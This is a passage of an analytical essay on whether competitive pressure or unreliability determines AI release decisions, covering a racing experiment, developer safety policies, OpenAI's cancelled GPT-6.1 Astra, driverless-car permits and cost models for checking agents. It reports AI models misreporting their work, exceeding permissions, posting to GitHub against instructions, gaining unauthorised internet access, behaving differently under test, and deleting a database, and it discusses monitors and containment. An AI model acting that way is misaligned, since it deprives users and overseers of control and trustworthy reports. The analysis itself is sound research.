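Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps forward instead of one, and paid more in that round whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

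Only winners faced the risk that came with choosing Unsafe. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the version, and a winner who chose it half the time had half that chance. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. On average, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

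The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rate of Unsafe choices was 56% in both versions, so the higher risk had no detectable effect. After seeing the early results, they added a version with a 10% maximum risk. The rate there was 64%, so people did take some account of the danger. The researchers had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices, but it did not.

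Fernández Domingos and Han's main findings come from analyses they had not planned in advance. The strongest is that participants copied their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In a fuller analysis, the effect was smaller for players whose own last move had been Safe, with odds about 1.9 times as high. When the researchers let each pair have its own underlying rate of risk-taking, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

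The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

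The game's payoffs show how the claim that rivals will release anyway can become true because players believe it. Suppose each player must choose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, with a maximum risk of 90%. If both choose Safe, each can expect 59 units, and if both choose Unsafe, each can expect 6.8. A player who chooses Safe against Unsafe can expect only 5.4, so anyone sure that the other will choose Unsafe does slightly better by choosing it too. But choosing Unsafe against Safe brings only about 12 units, so anyone sure that the other will choose Safe does much better by also choosing Safe. Each player's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and if both expect Unsafe, both will choose it.

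A laboratory game can show that this kind of pressure affects ordinary people even when little money is at stake, but not how strongly it affects companies, which have boards, regulators, reputations and more than one rival. Every participant in this experiment had a competitor, so there was no group working alone to show how much of the risk-taking competition caused. Because chance ended each game, players never chose when to release anything. The experiment therefore assumes a release date outside their control, which is what the argument from competition needs to establish.

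### What developers' own rules say about rivals

Developers' published safety policies are more direct evidence of how companies think about rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the framework, OpenAI may change these requirements for its own models if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

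Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The relevant clause in OpenAI's framework is narrower than that suggests, since it lets the company reduce its safeguards but not abandon them. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the critical level until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs. A lower requirement could still allow an earlier release if the missing safeguard would have taken months to build. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

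Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the main justification for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones.

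Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, makes the commitment to delay depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". This matches Jensen and colleagues' finding that a developer far ahead can be careful. The policy defines "highly capable" models as those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, so the clause does not govern ordinary product releases.

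Competitors can also make Anthropic more cautious. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the policy says it would strongly consider doing so. No revision up to July removed the link to competitors.

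These clauses show that two leading developers expect competition to influence their decisions, though both have an interest in blaming rivals for releases they want to make anyway. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen, so its policy is a plan for future pressure and not an admission that rivals have already forced a release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to bring in outside evaluators, which suggests that its leaders saw slowing down as something developers should do together.

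Neither policy is about everyday reliability. A misdirected payment harms the customer, who can cancel the contract, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. So a company that lets rivals influence its protections against mass deaths will not necessarily let them influence how many invoices its agent gets wrong.

### Competition to be more reliable

Competition can therefore raise the reliability required for release as well as lower it. If two companies sell invoice agents and one makes half as many errors, accounts departments have good reason to prefer it. An insurer could charge more to cover the worse agent, and a court could make its developer pay for the losses. In the example where delay is costly but possible, doubling the cost of failures has the same effect on the release date as halving the cost of delay. Without the research, the developer would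 then release in month 36 with a 1% failure rate instead of in month 24 with a 2% rate.

Jensen and colleagues say the safety tax in their model may be low or even negative where the market rewards only safe systems. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such a market, a developer that neglects safety also loses the race, and close competition need not lead anyone to neglect it.

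How far this applies to AI agents depends on what buyers can see and how much a mistake harms them. A buyer who can't tell an agent that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 1.3% of the time won't pay more for the better one. Until the difference shows up in use, its developer gains little from having delayed release to make it more reliable. Insurers need a record of losses before they can price a risk, and a new kind of agent doesn't have one. Courts act only after someone has been harmed, perhaps long after an early release has won the developer customers. These penalties are therefore likely to be weakest when a product is first released, which is also when developers are under the most pressure to be early.

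The companies that Pan and colleagues studied, like the users of coding assistants, also dealt with errors by limiting or reviewing the agent's work rather than waiting for a better product. Both observations come from agents already in use, so they leave out products that buyers rejected and developers never released. They show that developers can release agents early even when users demand reliability, at least where checking the work takes little effort.

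A developer under pressure to release can also limit what its product does at first. Jensen and colleagues note that a carmaker can enable self-driving only on highways or on city streets as well, and they expect the same level of safety to cost more when city streets are included. A carmaker facing a rival's launch could start with highways and add city streets once the system can handle them. Similarly, the invoice company could match its rival's release date with an agent that only drafts payments.

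## Cases in which unreliability stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its flagship model planned for October, and gave unreliability as the reason. The decision shows that rivals did not dictate OpenAI's release date, because the company would otherwise have launched the model despite its faults.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview for a Wall Street Journal report that Mint also carried. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what work it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within the task and permissions the user had given (scope adherence). It would go ahead without asking, and at times it used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Jain gave the Journal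 no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

The same model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, with better writing and a greater ability to complete difficult tasks without human help. It also showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes as stopping before a task is fully complete. That its reliability fell despite these improvements is evidence against the view that better models automatically become more reliable.

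In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". OpenAI had encountered this problem earlier in the summer, in a model designed to work alone for long periods. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, previous models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it found a way to post on public pages of GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to use only Slack, a workplace messaging service.

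Suppose the invoice agent is locked out of a supplier's website while handling 100 invoices. For 80 of them, it can find the missing details in emails that it has permission to read. For the other 20, the only way to get the details is to use a colleague's saved password, which is forbidden. An agent that always stops finishes none of the 100 and never oversteps, while one that always continues finishes all 100 and oversteps 20 times. Training that only makes the agent more or less persistent reduces one fault by increasing the other. But an agent that always took the permitted route, and recognised the forbidden one nine times in ten, would finish the 80 and overstep only twice. The trade-off Jain described therefore holds at a given level of judgement, but research that improves judgement can ease it.

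Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did not take any existing model off the market. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only at the start of September and had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about a week before the news broke. On 7 October the company published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for updated versions of those two models. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices are listed alongside its successor's in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

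OpenAI also kept the base model, the network that is trained further to make each finished version. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would use it for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, may well have come from that work.

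The new model has a mixed record on the problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI told users about the problem and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), said it was investigating the cause. OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than its predecessor at one kind of honest reporting, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra partly for dishonest reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra's lapses may have been much more serious, but OpenAI evidently does not require every new model to match the last one on every measure of reliability.

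### What the cancellation says about the two arguments

This episode is evidence against the view that competition leaves a developer no time to wait. OpenAI made its announcement a day before its annual developer conference, which it had used to launch new models and compete with Anthropic for programmers' business. It then fell behind on some measures before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and launched at a lower price. Both comparisons come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026).

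But the delay did OpenAI only modest harm, because it cancelled one version in a rapid series rather than a whole product line. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation, so customers got an improved Astra between 17 and 47 days later than they would have under the planned October launch. In the meantime they could use the existing Astra, which was about a month old when OpenAI cancelled its upgrade. A developer with nothing on sale would lose far more by holding back its first product, so this case is weak evidence of what such a developer would do.

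OpenAI also had unusual reasons to fear a bad release. During a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by late September OpenAI was also having to account for a series of smaller intrusions. Engadget reported that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. In the earlier example, where the developer can delay a release at some loss, it waits longer when failures would do more damage and a month's delay would do less, and both conditions held here. That account fits the cancellation as well as Critch's fixed bar does, and it fits the mixed results of GPT-6.2 Astra better.

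OpenAI was also raising its standard for release. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its main safety document and applying tougher safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model with GPT-6.1 Astra's test results might have passed in the spring. A series of accidents had pushed the standard up, whereas Critch assumed that it would stay fixed while research caught up. Research that only kept pace with the rising standard would not have brought any release forward.

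This case is useful mainly because the model's failures to stay within its permissions and its false reports prevented its release altogether, when one would expect them only to limit how much authority customers gave it. Both are weaknesses in unsupervised action. Staying within permissions matters more when a system can access more, since a model with no tools can't exceed its permissions by much, and false reports matter most when nobody checks the work.

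OpenAI could in principle have sold GPT-6.1 Astra with less authority, as the invoice company can sell its agent for drafts only. That works only if software enforces the limit, for example by never giving the agent the bank login. An instruction wouldn't be enough, because the model's fault was that it overstepped what users had authorised. Dishonest reports would also weaken supervision. A clerk who approves drafts may rely on the agent's note that it has confirmed a supplier's new bank details, and if the note is false, the clerk will approve a payment to a fraudster. Unless a system is reasonably honest about its work, even a cautious customer can't supervise it without a lot of effort.

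The tests behind such decisions have limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says the company tracks fixed sets of tests across model generations to catch regressions. It warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in use. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what the evaluator wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use.

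If that pattern holds generally, tests are better at ranking models than at measuring how often any one of them will fail. That supports the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI was comparing it with its predecessor. It gives less support to a claim that a model has met an absolute standard. Comparisons can also mislead if one model is better than another at recognizing tests, and OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi concludes that similar scores from one generation to the next mean the company is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as the models improve. This conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, since OpenAI's study found that its models behaved better in use than in tests.

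### Cancellations that nobody hears about

The Journal called GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, but nobody outside the companies knows how rare such cases are. A company does not have to explain why it abandoned a model it never announced. If it spends an extra month repairing faults before announcing a release date, outsiders see an ordinary launch. Reliability may therefore most often affect release dates in ways that outsiders cannot see.

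Developers largely decide what the public learns about cancelled models. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six accounts of unexpected or worrying model behaviour, but the scheme is voluntary. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first task is to examine models during training and internal use. A cancelled model would never get past those stages, so the assessors' reports could provide some of the missing information.

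OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators restrict what they can publish. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

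Most withheld products never become public, which makes competition look more powerful than it is. The cancellations that do become public probably overstate the role of unreliability. A company can gain some credit by announcing that it dropped a model for safety, but none by announcing that a model was too expensive to run or no better than a rival's. Suppose developers abandon 20 models, 5 for unreliability and 15 for commercial reasons, and disclose 2 of each. Unreliability then accounts for half of the known cancellations but only a quarter of the total. Counting public cases is therefore a poor way to judge how often developers hold models back, or why.

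### Faults in the model and faults in its safeguards

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in the model itself, which did things its user had not authorised. Other releases depend on safeguards, which are the filters, refusals and monitors that a developer adds to prevent misuse or harmful action. Either the model or its safeguards can fail without the other failing. A model that finds software flaws whenever someone asks is highly reliable in the ordinary sense, but that reliability makes it dangerous if its safeguards fail to stop a criminal from using it.

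OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches even the lower High level until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

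Safeguards were a condition of release for GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet tighter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model in September with its most powerful cyber features restricted. Anthropic similarly released one model under two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 has the stricter set and Claude Mythos 5.1 the looser, and who can use each version depends on its safeguards.

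A developer has good reason to divide its customers like this. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 cyber requests come from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks and wrongly refuses 2% of everything else lets one attack through and turns away about 20,000 legitimate requests. Attackers should be much rarer among security teams the developer has vetted, so it can use a looser filter for those teams without adding much risk. A more accurate filter would let it offer the same features to more people.

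OpenAI's rules prohibit releasing a model without adequate safeguards. After release, the accuracy of those safeguards determines how much of the model's ability each customer can use. Critch's argument applies quite directly to research on safeguards, because the lack of adequate safeguards may be the only thing preventing a model from being sold.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite weakness in its safeguards. The company tested whether models could exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which increased the potential for harm. In early tests, it was also less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

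OpenAI responded by making the model refuse more requests, and the release went ahead. Infobae reported that the company admitted that the stricter limits obstruct some legitimate research on software flaws, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a small group that it approved separately.

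GPT-6.1 Astra had no equally simple fix. A developer can often offset a weak filter by refusing whole categories of request, since most customers never ask for an exploit. But an agent may exceed its permissions on any long task, and a filter broad enough to prevent that would block much of the work customers pay for. However, OpenAI also uses monitors to catch a model's own unauthorised actions, and better monitors could make it acceptable to release a model that follows its limits less reliably.

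### Research, internal use and external release

The day after it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* what it requires of a model at three stages: research, where it trains and tests models in sandboxes; internal deployment, where its employees use them for practical work; and external deployment to people and organisations more broadly. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

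During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on a model to behave well, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. As a model gains broader access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

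According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can give models used internally access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. These models may be able to reach far more than one that answers questions for the public. Release therefore does not necessarily give a model more authority, but it does expose the model to many more people, in settings that OpenAI neither designs nor fully observes. The company says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but only most settings overall.

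Jain said OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Boston 25 News, 2026). OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model that posted to GitHub against instructions, closed the gaps it had exploited, and then resumed internal use on a limited scale. Unreliability reduced that model's authority inside the company, whereas in September it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

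OpenAI can be more lenient internally partly because it can intervene faster. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag that a model in training had gained limited internet access through a gap in the company's network restrictions. With Control Room in place, most of the delay in a similar incident would come from detecting the problem.

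After that incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them, so the halt can't explain its cancellation.

OpenAI says that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This is the most direct statement from a leading developer that reliability affects whether systems are released, though a company under investigation has an interest in sounding careful. The dates suggest a delay of weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, even with a cancelled version in between. Pauses in training may delay later models more, but an 11-day pause need not delay a release by 11 days if other work continues.

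### Supervised and driverless cars

Self-driving cars have a longer record, and a regulator controls part of the release decision. Carmakers have sold driver assistance widely for years even though it makes mistakes, because the driver is supposed to catch them. Tesla, which has offered Autopilot since 2015, recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 after the federal safety regulator found that Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla issued a software update with more warnings and checks on the driver, and continued to sell both the cars and Autopilot.

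A company that wants to remove the driver must meet much stricter conditions. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may operate on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers as a taxi service. The main stages for a driverless taxi company have been as follows.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows |
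|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel and a remote link to the car |
| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public outside a test programme |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Passenger rides without a driver, free of charge |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Passenger rides without a driver, for a fare |

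When the first companies obtained deployment permits, the rules required an applicant to describe where and in what conditions its cars would operate, and to certify that, based on its own tests, it was satisfied they were safe there. The DMV could refuse, but the rules set no maximum crash rate. The standard therefore depended on the company's evidence and the regulator's confidence in it, much as OpenAI's depends on a safety review.

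A company could also lose its permission. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise disputed part of that account, but an agency that relies on a company's evidence can hardly keep allowing its cars on the road if it stops trusting the company.

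California suspended Cruise's authority to drive unsupervised but left its permit for testing with a driver in place. The suspension was enough to close the business to customers. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need to grow and an increasingly competitive market. It said it would use the technology in driver assistance for private cars, a supervised product that still had buyers.

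Other companies continued, and at the end of 2025 Waymo was offering driverless rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It was the only company charging for such rides in California, where the DMV had approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory in November. Tesla's Bay Area ride service still had a person in the driver's seat because the company had no permit to carry passengers without one.

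Cruise and Waymo were close rivals in San Francisco, and in August 2023 the CPUC let both charge for driverless rides at any hour. Competition gave each company a reason to hurry, but neither could launch a paid service without the state's approval. Where a regulator can refuse permission, a rival's launch date may lead a company to apply sooner or present its evidence as favorably as possible, but it does not force the company to launch an unready product.

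### Products worth little under supervision

A taxi company gains very little from a self-driving car that still needs a driver. If a driver costs $25 an hour and completes two rides in that time, each ride costs $12.50 in wages, and a company that keeps the driver as a supervisor pays those wages on top of the cost of the technology. A private motorist is in the car anyway and supervises it unpaid. The same unreliable system can therefore be a good product for private motorists even if it is a very poor one for taxi companies.

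Let m be the least authority at which a product is worth buying, and let A(r) be the most authority that customers or regulators will allow a system of reliability r. A developer that wants to make sales can release the product once A(r) reaches m. For an invoice agent that sells as a drafting tool, m is close to zero, so better reliability increases the agent's authority but doesn't affect whether it is released. If m is fully unsupervised operation, the product can't be released until A(r) reaches that level, so the system receives high authority as soon as it is released.

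The value of m depends on costs as well as on the type of work. Suppose the invoice agent saves $3 of a clerk's time per invoice when it drafts payments for review and $6 when it makes them without review. If the agent costs $4 per invoice to run, only the unreviewed version is worth buying, and the developer must wait until customers will trust the agent with payments. If the running cost falls to $1, the drafting version is also worth buying, and the developer can release it immediately. Mynavi News reports that the average cost of a task on Artificial Analysis's index fell from $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra to $4.00 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If costs keep falling like this, more products will be worth using under supervision, and fewer releases will depend on reliability.

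The same reasoning helps explain why OpenAI did not sell GPT-6.1 Astra with less authority. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so an upgrade was worth only what it added. GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better, but much of its advantage was that it could finish long tasks without help. A version that had to stop for approval at every step would have lost most of that. For customers who wanted an agent, the upgrade was more like a driverless taxi than driver assistance, although the Astra line as a whole sells well to people who check its work.

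## How reliability limits the authority a system is given

A customer who lets an invoice agent pay bills without review saves a clerk's time but bears the cost of mistakes the clerk would have caught. Skipping review makes sense when the time saved is worth more than those mistakes cost. The same comparison shows how reliable an agent must be before it makes sense to give it a particular kind of authority.

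### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction f of invoices. A check catches a share d of those failures, each uncaught failure loses the customer an amount L, and each check costs c. On average a check prevents a loss of f × d × L, so the customer should skip it when

f × d × L < c

Suppose an AI agent pays a customer's invoices and a clerk checks each payment. If a wrong payment loses the customer $500, the clerk catches 80% of errors and each check costs $3 of her time, checking breaks even when the agent fails on 0.75% of invoices. An agent that fails on 2% needs the clerk, because each $3 check prevents an average of $8 in losses. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a check prevents only $2 on average, so the customer should drop it. If a wrong payment loses $50,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.0075%, or about one failure in 13,000 invoices.

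The quality of the check matters as much as the size of the loss. If a tired clerk catches only 20% of errors, the threshold for a $500 loss rises to 3%, so under the rule the agent with a 2% error rate would pay invoices without review. The customer would then lose an average of $10 per invoice, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. A sensible customer would fix the check or stop using the agent.

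The rule compares only checked and unchecked use, so it can't show whether to use the agent at all. In the earlier example, the agent saved $3 per invoice by drafting and $6 by paying without review. If it cost $1 to run and clerks working by hand made no mistakes, the cheapest arrangement would depend on the failure rate as follows.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Pay without review | Draft for review | Handle by hand |
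|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Below 0.75% | 0.75% to 2% | Above 2% |
| $50,000 | Below 0.0075% | 0.0075% to 0.02% | Above 0.02% |

An agent can be very unreliable and still be useful for drafts if the clerk catches almost all of its errors. If she catches 80% of them, an agent that fails on 8% of invoices is worth using for drafts only when an uncaught error costs less than $125. Real clerks make mistakes too, so these figures somewhat understate the agent's value.

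The loss in the rule is whatever the company using the agent has to pay, which may be less than the harm. A company that can leave losses with its customers will therefore stop checking too early. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

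Customers also need evidence that the agent's failure rate is below the threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.75%, a customer would have to see about 400 invoices in a row without a failure. For 0.0075%, the customer would have to see about 40,000, which would take four years at a firm with 10,000 invoices a year. An agent may therefore be reliable enough for large payments long before any single customer can confirm it.

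### Spending limits, read-only access and reversible actions

A customer who can't reduce an agent's failure rate can often limit the loss from each error. The agent should act without review only when that loss, L, is below c / (f × d), where c is the cost of a check, f is the failure rate and d is the share of errors the check catches. If an error never loses more than the amount of the invoice, this gives a spending limit, which doubles when the failure rate halves. With a $3 check that catches 80% of errors, the limit is about $188 for an agent that fails on 2% of invoices, $375 at 1% and $3,750 at 0.1%.

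Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's service agent that must refer any refund above $500 to a supervisor. On the figures used here, that limit would suit an agent with a failure rate of 0.75%. But a limit on each payment doesn't cap the total. If the agent misread every invoice from one supplier after a software update, a hundred wrong payments of $180 would add up to $18,000. A cautious customer would therefore cap the daily total as well.

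Making payments reversible has the same effect as making them smaller. If the bank can recover 90% of a misdirected $500 payment, the loss falls to $50 and the threshold failure rate rises from 0.75% to 7.5%. Holding each payment for a day before sending it could have much the same effect, provided someone notices the error in that time.

Read-only access limits the possible harm further. If the agent can look up invoices but can't change or pay anything, a mistake might waste $2 of someone's time, so a $3 check wouldn't be worth it at any failure rate. The remaining danger is that the agent could leak what it reads. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed agents for which they had an answer retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

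As with GPT-6.1 Astra, these limits work only if software enforces them. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### How errors compound over many steps

Paying an invoice may take a few steps, but customers also want agents for longer work, such as reconciling a year's accounts. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

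| Success per step | All 10 steps correct | All 100 steps correct | Steps before the chance falls below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 105 |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person must check its work about every 10 steps to have at least a 90% chance of finding it still correct. At 99.9%, the person can check about every 105 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent work alone for about ten times as long.

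Frequent checks help little if they miss the errors. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 unchecked steps correctly. If a person checks after every ten steps and corrects 80% of the stretches that contain a mistake, the chance rises to 82%, and it would reach 100% only if the person caught every mistake.

When an error only means repeating work, better reliability lengthens the interval between checks more slowly. Suppose a check costs $3 and finds every error, and after an error the agent must redo everything since the last check at $1 a step. The cheapest interval is about 16 steps at 99% reliability per step and about 53 at 99.9%. A tenfold drop in the error rate only roughly triples the time the agent works alone, because an error in a longer interval wastes more work.

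Real errors are not independent, and some agents detect that something has gone wrong and recover. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer support agents for a simulated online shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Several models searched for the name with a space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and tried a different search. An agent that does this consistently will do better on long tasks than the formula predicts.

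An early error can also make later ones more likely. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose behaviour deteriorated over long conversations. Microsoft responded on the intensive margin, keeping the product on the market but limiting the length of conversations.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and have each model attempt the same tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both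 horizons measure task difficulty in human time, and the AI agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand account from Blockchain.News, puts the 80% horizon at just over three hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cuts the task length to about a fifth.

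If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would imply a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80%. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the model finds some fairly short tasks hard and some long ones easy. METR found this pattern in GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

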